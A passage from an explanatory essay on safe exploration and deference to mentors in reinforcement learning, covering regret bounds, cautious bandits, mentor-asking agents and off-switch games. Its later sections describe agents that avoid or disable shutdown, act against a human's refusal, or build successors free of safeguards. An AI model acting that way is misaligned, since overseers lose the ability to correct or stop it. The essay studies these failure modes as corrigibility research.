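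Two deletion agents show why this is hard. One thinks the server has a 0.0005 probability of being live and uses CVaR with a 1% tail. The other thinks the probability is 0.05 and maximises expected utility. Both score running the job at −49.05, so both decline. Offering them the 99% check doesn't distinguish them either, because both would run the job after a clean result and decline after a flag. A job with a known risk would distinguish them. If the server is certainly a test copy, but a random fault gives the script a 0.0005 chance of wiping the live machine, the CVaR agent still declines and the expected-utility agent runs the job, provided it believes the stated odds.

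## Learning when a single trial can be fatal

Participants in these experiments could always start another round, and most theory of trial-and-error learning assumes that agents have the same chance. Liaw and Plaut point out that this theory usually assumes that rewards have a lower limit, that the environment resets after each episode, or that the agent can reach any state from any other. Each of these assumptions makes it reasonable to try everything, because later success can make up for any mistake.

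Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once. If a bad try loses at most 1 unit of reward, trying ten options loses at most 10, which is negligible over a million rounds. But if one of the ten options destroys the agent, an agent using such an algorithm is certain to try it within the first ten rounds.

### Heaven or Hell

Dropping these assumptions without adding others makes the problem impossible to solve. Liaw and Plaut illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action has unlimited positive reward and the other has unlimited negative reward. The agent has no way to know which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

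If the agent also had a safe third action, always taking it would avoid Hell, but the agent would miss Heaven and never find out which action led there. Any useful guarantee must therefore assume that the agent can learn about a dangerous action before taking it.

### Why some agents must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that meeting even a weak performance guarantee can be fatal to an agent. An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This guarantee is weak because even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it.

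Suppose such an agent has pulled a lever 100 times, gained nothing from it, and stopped. In another possible world, consistent with everything the agent has seen, the 101st pull brings the maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers that world too, and the agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it must eventually pull the lever again. The same argument then applies to the 102nd pull and every pull after it. It also applies to any finite sequence of actions that a computer program could specify, as long as the agent keeps getting the opportunity to start it.

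Suppose that pulling the lever has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving 10,000 pulls is only about 0.005%, and this approaches zero with further pulls. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call this incapacitation because an agent with ordinary abilities in the real world could nearly always find a way to destroy itself.

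The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring. The theorem also gives no timescale, so it doesn't show that a particular agent will come to harm within its working life. The main lesson is that designers shouldn't require this kind of optimality in a dangerous world.

An agent that maximises expected utility under its own prior doesn't have to try everything. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start gives an average value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will ever come falls to 1/103.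 Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. It may miss a reward twice as large as the one it gets, which seems a reasonable risk.

### Committing or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that either commits or abstains in each round, and they replace the usual assumptions with one about similarity. Each input consists of n numbers, and committing means following a policy that works well on familiar inputs. For a deletion agent, an input might describe how a server differs from the machines where engineers tested a clean-up script.

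The most familiar input is at the origin, where committing has a positive reward. The distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Rewards for committing must satisfy

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

for some constant L, so similar inputs have similar rewards. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity. With L = 1, committing at distance 5 can't have an expected reward below −5. The agent can therefore limit its possible loss on a new input before committing.

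This still isn't enough if the agent ignores how unfamiliar the input is. Liaw and Plaut's first impossibility proof has three steps:

1. Let the reward for committing be 1 − L × distance, so that it falls steadily as inputs get stranger.
2. Draw the inputs from a distribution whose average distance from the origin is infinite.
3. An agent that always commits in the first round then has an expected regret of at least L × (average distance) − 1, which is infinite.

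The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, meets the condition in the second step. In its standard form, half of all inputs are within a distance of 1, but about one in 1,600 is more than 1,000 away. Inputs ten times as far away are about a tenth as common but cause ten times the loss, so the expected loss grows without limit as the agent counts more distant inputs. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first or committing with a fixed probability doesn't help. But if the average distance is finite, one blind commitment has a finite expected loss, so the theorem doesn't rule out all careless exploration.

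The other proof shows that caution has limits too. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at distance T.

1. In one possible world, committing always pays 1. In the other, it always pays 1 − LT.
2. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it commits.
3. If it never commits, it loses T in the good world.
4. If it commits even once, it loses at least LT − 1 in the bad world.

With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that never commits loses 1,000 in the good world, and an agent that commits once loses at least 999 in the bad one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent's expected regret is at least 499.5 whatever it does. This is a version of Heaven or Hell with finite stakes. Regret grows in proportion to T, so the agent can't guarantee that its average regret will shrink to zero.

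### Exploring inside a trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm needs to know T, L and the amount of noise in the rewards. It works as follows:

1. Define a trusted region containing all inputs within a distance of ln T from the origin.
2. Divide the region into cells of width w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. If an input is outside the region, abstain.
4. If it is inside, commit unless past rewards in its cell have shown that committing there is harmful.

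The test for harm is

average reward in the cell + margin for noise + L√n × w < 0

The last term allows for differences between inputs in the same cell. Once a cell meets this condition, the agent abstains there permanently. The algorithm is therefore optimistic inside the region, like an upper confidence bound method, and its caution comes from the region's boundary.

Suppose T is a million, L = 1, each input is a single number, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The region extends 13.8 in each direction, each cell is 0.01 wide, and no commitment has an expected loss of more than about 13.8. If the average reward in a cell is −1, the agent has to commit there about 115 times before it has enough evidence to stop. Near the edge, where the average reward could be as low as −12.8, a single commitment is usually enough. So the agent finds harmful cells by committing in them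 and taking losses, which is acceptable only if it can withstand losses of this size.

Apart from the cost of abstaining outside the region, Liaw and Plaut prove that regret grows no faster than

T^((n+1)/(n+2))

if constants and logarithms are ignored. For a million rounds, this is 10,000 in one dimension, or 0.01 per round. In ten dimensions it is about 316,000, or 0.32 per round.

These figures show how regret grows, but they aren't usable limits. The bound also contains a factor of (ln T)^(n+1), which is about 191 for a million rounds in one dimension. That raises 10,000 to 1.9 million, whereas an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. Even ignoring the other constants, the bound falls below the maximum loss from always abstaining only after about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about 10^390 in ten. With a million rounds in ten dimensions, the trusted region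 contains more than 10^16 cells, so the agent will hardly ever see the same cell twice unless the inputs are tightly clustered.

Each time the agent abstains on an input outside the region, its regret grows by at most 1. The total increase is negligible if inputs are normally distributed with a spread of about 1. If they follow the standard Cauchy distribution, about 4.6% fall outside the region, so abstaining where the agent should have committed could add about 46,000 to its regret over a million rounds.

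In Liaw and Plaut's simulations with one-dimensional inputs, their algorithm did well in all four combinations of two input distributions and two reward functions. A standard bandit algorithm did well in three, including one where unfamiliar inputs were harmful but rare. It did terribly in the fourth, where unfamiliar inputs were both harmful and common. These results support the theory, but Liaw and Plaut didn't compare their algorithm with any other cautious learner because they found none that would allow a fair comparison.

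The smoothness assumption is the main obstacle to using the algorithm for deletion jobs. A test copy and a live server may differ in only one setting, yet deleting the copy gains 1 and deleting the live server loses 1,000. If they are 0.1 apart, L must be at least 10,010. The trusted region stays the same size however large L is, so over a million rounds the algorithm would allow a single commitment with an expected loss of up to about 138,000. Engineers would have to describe servers in a way that puts live ones far from test copies, which would require already knowing most of what the agent is trying to learn.

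The region also grows with T, so an agent with more rounds ahead of it accepts larger single losses. That makes sense if later rounds can make up for them. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, every loss in their model becomes tolerable over a long enough period, so the model doesn't cover traps the agent can never leave.

### Paying for exploration from a known baseline

Some agents can explore more freely because they have a reliable source of income. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. The agent must satisfy

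total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

in every round, where μ₀ is the average reward of the default option and α is the slack, here 0.1.

If the default earns 0.5 per round and the agent must average at least 0.45, each round with the default adds 0.05 to the agent's surplus. A new option might earn nothing, a shortfall of 0.45, so the agent plays the default nine times before its first experiment. Wu and colleagues' algorithm then follows an upper-confidence-bound rule whenever the surplus would cover the shortfall under a pessimistic estimate of the next option's reward, and otherwise plays the default. The constraint adds regret roughly in proportion to 1/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the default's average reward and α is the fraction of it the agent may give up, so halving α roughly doubles the added regret. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do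 much better.

This works because they assume that every option's average reward is between 0 and 1. If a new option could have an average reward of −1,000, the agent would need to build up reward for about 20,000 rounds before trying it once. If the possible loss had no limit, the agent could never try the option. The deletion agent also can't build up any reward to risk on experiments, because its fallback earns 0 and 10% of 0 is 0.

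The constraint also applies to average rewards rather than actual ones. It would allow a deletion job with a 0.0005 chance of losing 1,000, because the job's average reward is still positive.

### Expanding a region already known to be safe

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for the setting with the highest score while avoiding any setting that scores below a safety limit. It begins with settings known to be safe and works outwards. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in tuning robots and medical treatments.

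Suppose a doctor is adjusting a dose, and the patient's comfort score must stay at 0 or above. The doctor knows that a dose of 10 mg scores at least 6 and that comfort changes by at most 2 points per milligram, so every dose from 7 to 13 mg is safe. If a trial at 13 mg shows that comfort is at least 4, doses up to 15 mg are safe too. In each round, SafeOpt considers safe settings that might be the best or might show that other settings are safe, and it tries the one whose score is most uncertain.

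SafeOpt can't cross a dangerous gap, so if doses from 16 to 20 mg are harmful and 25 mg is the best, it will never find the best dose. It also needs the right limit on how fast comfort changes with dose. If comfort could fall by 5 points per milligram, the score at 13 mg could be as low as −9 instead of at least 0. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating this limit from trials is circular, because those trials would already have to be safe.

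Measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt also needs valid error bounds. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used rules of thumb instead. They ran SafeOpt with a common rule of thumb 10,000 times on one test function, and 2,862 runs broke the safety limit. The algorithm had a correct limit on the function's rate of change, so the error bounds were the likely cause. A test on one function doesn't give a failure rate for practical uses, but it shows that a proof of safety may not apply to the software people run.

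Fiedler and colleagues propose a version of SafeOpt whose safety no longer depends on a limit on the function's overall complexity, which engineers can rarely work out. It still needs a limit on how fast the function changes. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to robots that must respect several safety limits at once, and *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) reduces the computation. Both methods still start from a known safe setting.

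### A budget that must not run out

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies an agent with no safe option. The agent starts with a budget B, adds each reward (between −1 and 1) to it, and must stop if the budget reaches zero.

The option with the best average isn't always the one to start with. Suppose the budget is 3 and the agent has these two options:

| | Chance of +1 | Chance of −1 | Average reward | Chance of eventual ruin |
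|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 5% | 0.15 | 1.6% |
| Fast | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 12.5% |

The chance of ruin here is (chance of −1 / chance of +1)^B. Over 10,000 rounds, the fast option earns about 2,600 on average and the steady one about 1,500. An agent that uses the steady option until its budget reaches 20 and then switches earns about 2,900, because by then the fast option is very unlikely to ruin it.

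A real agent has to learn which options are good while its budget is still small. Riou and colleagues prove that for any policy, there are some sets of options on which another policy would earn more, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, an agent with a budget of 1 is finished if its first pull loses, so a policy that starts with option A does badly when only B is good, and vice versa. They therefore look for a policy that no other policy can beat in some cases without doing worse in others. Their policy focuses on survival at first and explores for higher rewards as the budget grows.

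They assume that at least one option gives the agent some chance of never running out of budget. The limit on losses matters just as much, because careful budgeting gives no protection if a single pull could lose 1,000 and the budget is 20.

| Approach | Source of safety | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw and Plaut | Acting only on fairly familiar inputs | Known limit on how fast rewards change; abstaining is safe |
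| Conservative bandits | Savings from a default option | Default earns a positive amount; limited average losses |
| SafeOpt | Small steps from known safe actions | A safe starting point; known limit on how fast safety changes; valid error bounds |
| Survival bandits | Building up a budget first | Some option can survive; small losses per round |

### The cost of declining

An agent that avoids an action learns nothing about it, so false pessimism can last. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* traces the name to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

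Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 5 with probability 0.1. Its average reward is 0.4, which is better than declining. An agent tries it repeatedly but gives up for good if its average result falls below 0. A single loss in the first five tries brings the average below 0, so at least 41% of such agents abandon a good action. By contrast, an agent that is too optimistic about a bad action keeps trying it and discovers its mistake.

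The bias can arise even if the learner only samples an option less after bad results, rather than avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of someone learning about an option whose results have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They take two samples, then ten more if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. Their expected final average is −0.141, and it is negative 58.7% of the time, because ten new results dilute a good first impression more than one new result dilutes a bad one. In expectation, an initial average of 1 shrinks to 1/6, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3.

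Bayesian updating removes part of this bias. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average, but that most of them still end up with estimates below their prior mean if they sample more after good news and if rewards and priors are normally distributed. The average is still right because a few large overestimates balance the many small underestimates.

Early on, an agent usually underestimates the risk of a rare disaster. If each deletion has an independent 0.002 chance of wiping live data, an agent that runs 100 deletions has an 82% chance of seeing no harm, and a simple average would then put the risk at zero. Overestimating the risk through the hot stove effect is more of a problem when the agent has seen a false alarm, a near miss or a minor loss and treats it as evidence of something much worse.

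People's false beliefs may last longer when they are trying to avoid losses. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two identical bags after 16 draws rigged to make one bag seem better. The researchers found no lasting bias when the balls brought gains or nothing, but they found signs of one in both choices and estimates when the balls brought losses or nothing. They tested gains and losses in separate experiments, so this comparison is weaker than a direct test.

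In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people adapted more slowly when an option improved than when it got worse, and missing evidence was only part of the cause. When they saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% after a decline. When they also saw what the other option would have given them, the figures were 52% and 64%. The extra information roughly halved the gap.

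Denrell and March find that learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias against risky and new options. But it also makes an agent more likely to persist with bad options, which is a bad tradeoff if one of them could be fatal. An agent facing a possibly fatal option needs evidence it can get without trying that option.

### Cheaper evidence

A simulation lets an agent make fatal mistakes without consequences. Cohen and colleagues list simulation among existing approaches to safe exploration, with self-driving cars as an example. The deletion agent could run its script on an isolated copy of the server and see which files disappear. Suppose this test reveals 90% of the faults that could harm live data and never gives a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of harm from 0.002 to about 0.0002, which is below the break-even point. But more clean runs would not lower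 it further if the remaining faults involve a connection that the copy lacks.

Small trials expose the agent to real conditions but limit the damage. Wu and colleagues mention companies that test a new web page on a small share of their visitors, and Riou and colleagues describe how medicines go through several stages of testing, with rules for stopping a trial early if patients do badly. This works when a smaller trial does proportionately less harm. Testing a deletion script on one backed-up file is useful if the danger is that it deletes the wrong files, but reveals little about a fault that appears only when the disk is busy. Rare harms also take many trials to rule out. An agent needs about 3,000 independent trials without harm before it can be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.001 per trial.

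Observing others can carry even less risk, because they have already taken it. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online research summary, notes that friends and bosses can correct people's false pessimism by exposing them to activities they would otherwise have avoided. The deletion agent could study logs of past deletions by human engineers. But the engineers probably chose servers they had good reason to think were safe, so a clean record may reflect their judgement more than the safety of the script. If the logs don't record those reasons, the agent can copy the engineers' choices on similar servers, but it would learn more by asking them about the current server.

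## Asking a mentor for help

A mentor can show an agent which action is safe before the agent tries any. In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, an agent can let a mentor who knows the safe action act in its place, and learn by watching without anyone taking the fatal action.

One question is enough there because the agent has only one choice to get right. The deletion agent gets a new server each time and would be of little use if it asked about every one, so it needs a way to tell which earlier answers apply to the current server.

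### Carrying advice from one case to another

Plaut and colleagues judge an agent by its probability of getting through every round without a catastrophe. Suppose the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99999 in each round and the agent with probability 0.9999. Over 1,000 rounds, the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.990 and the agent with probability 0.905. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability minus its own, or 0.085. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only which action the mentor takes when asked. This matches practice, where people find out only whether a catastrophe happened.

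To let the agent reuse answers, they assume "local generalization":

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a on input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action. If L = 0.5 and two servers are 0.002 apart, using the mentor's action for one server on the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

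The same problem arises here as with Liaw and Plaut's smoothness assumption, because a live server and a test copy may differ in only one setting. Plaut and colleagues respond with a medical example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the X-rays would put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to have this description or know L, but it does need to measure accurately how far the current case is from earlier ones. Building a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem.

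### Why a few questions aren't enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that asks too rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this by spreading inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and dividing that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The safe action varies independently between sections, so the mentor's answer in one gives the agent no information about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

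Suppose L = 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections, the agent asks no question and can only guess. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, with an average risk of one in 40,000 each time. Its chance of surviving the run is therefore about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while the mentor would have survived for certain.

The number of sections can be neither too large nor too small. With a million sections, each mistake would be so mild that an agent could guess every time and still survive with probability 88%. With only a few hundred, the agent could ask about every section. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, there is always a number in between that makes catastrophe nearly certain. This is true of any algorithm, even one that knows L and all the inputs in advance.

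### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The mentor in this proof follows a rule with thousands of unrelated parts. An agent needs fewer answers to learn a simpler rule, such as "delete any server that has been idle for at least k days", where k is unknown. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. For cutoff rules like this one, their main theorem also requires inputs that are reasonably spread out, so that an adversary can't keep choosing servers right next to the cutoff.

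In each round, their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Pick a policy at random, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor.
2. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor anyway, and give less weight to the policies that disagree.
3. Otherwise, see which action the chosen policy recommends. If the mentor hasn't taken that action on a similar enough input, ask.
4. If the mentor has, take the action.

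The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If each input is a single number, L = 1 and the run has a million rounds, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of about 0.01. The agent asks about 100,000 questions, or one every ten rounds. Over a billion rounds, the added risk falls to about 0.001 and the agent asks in about 3% of rounds. Both figures approach zero as the run gets longer.

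An agent's chance of having caused a catastrophe can never fall during a run, but an agent that plans a longer run applies a stricter similarity test from the start. The guarantee is weak when inputs are complicated. With ten numbers per input and a million rounds, the same formulas give an added risk of 0.52 and a question to the mentor in 72% of rounds.

### Actions with lasting effects

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe doesn't need to get anything done. In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues add rewards and let each action affect which situation comes next, with no resets. They prove that the agent's regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

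The proof treats straying from the mentor's path as the catastrophe to avoid. If the total probability of straying over T rounds is at most R, and the agent loses at most 1 per round after straying, it loses at most about T × R overall. If each input is one number and there are a million rounds, R is about 0.032, so the agent loses about 32,000, or 0.032 per round. If each input is ten numbers, it loses about 0.53 per round, again ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest giving the agent a set of past examples so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking. The algorithm also ignores the rewards it receives, so it can't learn to do better than a mediocre mentor.

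### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can outperform its mentor (called an "advisor"). The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value (a "trap"), and must take the best action with at least some small probability. For example, an advisor who picks the best action one time in ten is good enough, as long as the other nine aren't traps.

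The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the world and how the advisor would behave in it. It regularly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If there is even one under which the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates to the advisor.

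Suppose the agent wants to delete a server's files but hasn't ruled out that the server is live. The advisor would never delete a live server's files, so the agent lets the advisor decide. If the advisor deletes them, the server wasn't live, and the agent can safely do the same on that server in future. If the advisor leaves them alone, the agent learns less, because the advisor may also leave a test copy alone.

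For an agent that plans about a million rounds ahead, Kosoy's bounds give a total regret of about 32,000 with about 32 delegations, ignoring constants. But the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and ten hypotheses multiply the regret bound by more than 30. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, which might be around 3% with a handful of hypotheses and a million-round horizon. If the evidence lowered the probability of "live" to 0.002, the agent would drop that hypothesis and delete the files without asking. The regret bound includes the losses from discarding the true hypothesis, but the discarding rule is still a serious weakness if the loss would be catastrophic.

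### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses, such as every world that a computer could simulate. The agent adds world-models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those worlds. The three theories about the backed-up server had posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so an agent with β = 0.95 would consider only the first two. With β = 0.99, it would also consider the third, in which the server takes over from the live one.

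To decide whether to ask, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It hands control to the mentor if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the reward of 1 more than half the time.

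Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event E that isn't too hard to compute, the agent never causes E before the mentor does, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world. The proof imagines a second world that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is 0. No observation can tell the two worlds apart before E happens, so the second always keeps c times the probability of the first. If β is high enough, the agent takes the second world into account and sees no value in causing E.

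The required β can be extremely close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, michaelcohen (2020) writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism people could trust. Rohin Shah comments there that the agent might always defer to the mentor. The agent would also run far too slowly to be practical, except with very simple sets of world-models.

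### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from an ordinary average. Their agent's real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a penalty of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts for its best plan falls to −1 or below.

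A one-step version shows how this works. If L = 99, an ordinary reward is 1, and even the best plan has a probability p of the penalty, the predicted value is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

This falls to −1 when p = 0.02, so a 2% chance of the penalty triggers a handover. In general, the threshold is p = 2/(L + 1), so an agent with L = 999 hands over at a probability of 0.002. If the agent had an option certain to give 0, it would take that instead of handing over. In an unfamiliar situation, however, the agent can't rule out the penalty whatever it does.

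The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, to learn good strategies from its mentors. At step t, it starts such an exploration with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The mentor's share of time in control falls more slowly than this probability, because each exploration lasts many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an exploration takes about 115 steps at step 1,000 and 230 at step 1,000,000. The mentor would be in control about 93% of the time around step 1,000, 70% around step 1,000,000 and still 26% around step one billion.

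Ebtekar and Cohen prove two theorems, the first about capability. In all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's prospects are at least nearly as good as they would be under its best mentor. Ignoring constants, that allows about 10,000 exceptions in a million steps. But the constants are so large that, with L = 99, one term of the bound means the theorem guarantees nothing until about 2 × 10^14 steps.

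The second theorem is about safety. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent never causes event E before a mentor does. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E, and C is a constant. The reason is much the same as for the pessimistic agent. The prior includes worlds in which E brings the penalty forever, and the shorter the program for E, the more probable those worlds are.

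Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L, and the capability bound grows with the square of L. Guarding against events that take ten more bits to describe would therefore make the bound about a million times looser. Ebtekar and Cohen think experiments are needed to find out whether any setting is both safe and useful.

| Agent | When it asks | Performance it approaches | Main requirements |
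|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | The case is unfamiliar, or at random | The mentor's | Known class of policies; accurate measure of similarity |
| Kosoy | Under some remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never take the action | The best possible | Few hypotheses; an advisor who avoids every trap |
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor's prospects look better than the agent's worst case | At least the mentor's | True world among the models; vast computing power |
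| Ebtekar and Cohen | Predicted value is −1 or lower, or at random | At least the best mentor's | True world among the models; an uncomputable prior |

### Catastrophes that the safety theorems miss

Both safety theorems cover events that are simple and unprecedented, but a catastrophe may be neither. "The agent runs a command that no mentor has ever run" is easy to recognise, but recognising "the agent does something its owner would regard as a disaster" might take a very long program. Nobody knows the value of C for a real system, so an owner can't calculate which events a given L covers.

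The program must also recognise the event from the agent's own record of actions, observations and rewards. If a live server looks exactly like a test copy to the agent, no program can pick out the deletions that destroyed live data. If mentors have deleted hundreds of test copies, deleting a live server that looks like one is no longer unprecedented.

Delayed harm is harder to cover. Taking an action that will probably lead to a disaster next month is itself an event, but michaelcohen notes that this event may be much harder to compute than the disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen also worry that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop the successor.

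The theorems also rule out some good events. If curing a disease would be unprecedented and simple to recognise, the agent can't be the first to do it, even if no mentor is capable of it. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that they were safe.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

In all these designs, a programmer writes the rule for handing control to the mentor. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent might have its own reason to defer. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. It aims to maximise the human's utility U from the action but is unsure what U is. If the human approves the action whenever U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching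 off. Good's theorem gives the same result for free evidence, which here is the human's decision.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses the example of a robot that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. The first two rows below are Neth's, and the third continues the pattern. In each row, the robot treats every value in the range as equally likely:

| Alice's utility from the hotel | Book at once | Defer to Alice | Gain from deferring |
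|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The incentive therefore fades as the robot learns what Alice wants. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a forum post, argues that uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent cautious, because an agent that is unsure but expects to learn nothing more will act on its average estimate. One commenter accepts that such an agent would resist being switched off, and sees no harm in this if its beliefs about human preferences are sound, but worries that nobody knows how to guarantee sound beliefs. That seems to me the right way to state the problem, since people mainly want an off switch for cases where the agent's beliefs are wrong.

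The incentive can also disappear if the robot doubts the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In Neth's second case, suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because the robot mishears her. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

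If ε is above about 1.2%, this is below 40, so the robot books without asking. Hearing Alice's answer would never make it worse off if it were free to ignore her. But with ε = 2%, it would book even if she refused, because booking would still be worth about +2.8 on average.

A large possible loss makes the incentive to ask more robust. In the deletion job with p = 0.0005, running the job is worth +0.4995, and asking an owner who errs with probability ε is worth about 1 − 1.5ε, so the agent should ask unless the owner is wrong more than a third of the time. But if the agent mistakenly estimates p as 0.00001, it will run the job without asking any owner who is wrong more than about 1% of the time. Whether the agent asks depends on its own probability estimates, so the incentive is weakest when it is wrongly confident that the job is safe.

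*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, the deletion agent may act without asking because it has seen logs proving that a server is a test copy and expects the owner, who hasn't seen them, to refuse. Letting the agent and the human communicate never lowers their expected payoff, but limited communication can make the agent defer less.

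*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an approach that doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes it, the agent's utilities are lexicographic, so a lower-ranked goal only breaks ties between options that are equal on the higher-ranked ones. If keeping the off switch working ranks above the task, the agent still has a reason to defer after it has learned everything about its owner. However, it is difficult to define a working off switch in a way that covers every method of disabling it.

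### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

An agent can have low regret and still be dangerous if it matches a dangerous mentor. For example, if the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long run, an agent that performs equally badly has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

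How much damage a single mistake by the mentor does depends on the design. Kosoy's agent assumes that anything the advisor does is safe, so one fatal mistake can teach it that a trap is harmless. Cohen and Hutter's theorem gives no protection against an event once the mentor has caused it. Ebtekar and Cohen's protection weakens gradually. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors would have to cause the event 36 times before the agent could cause it.

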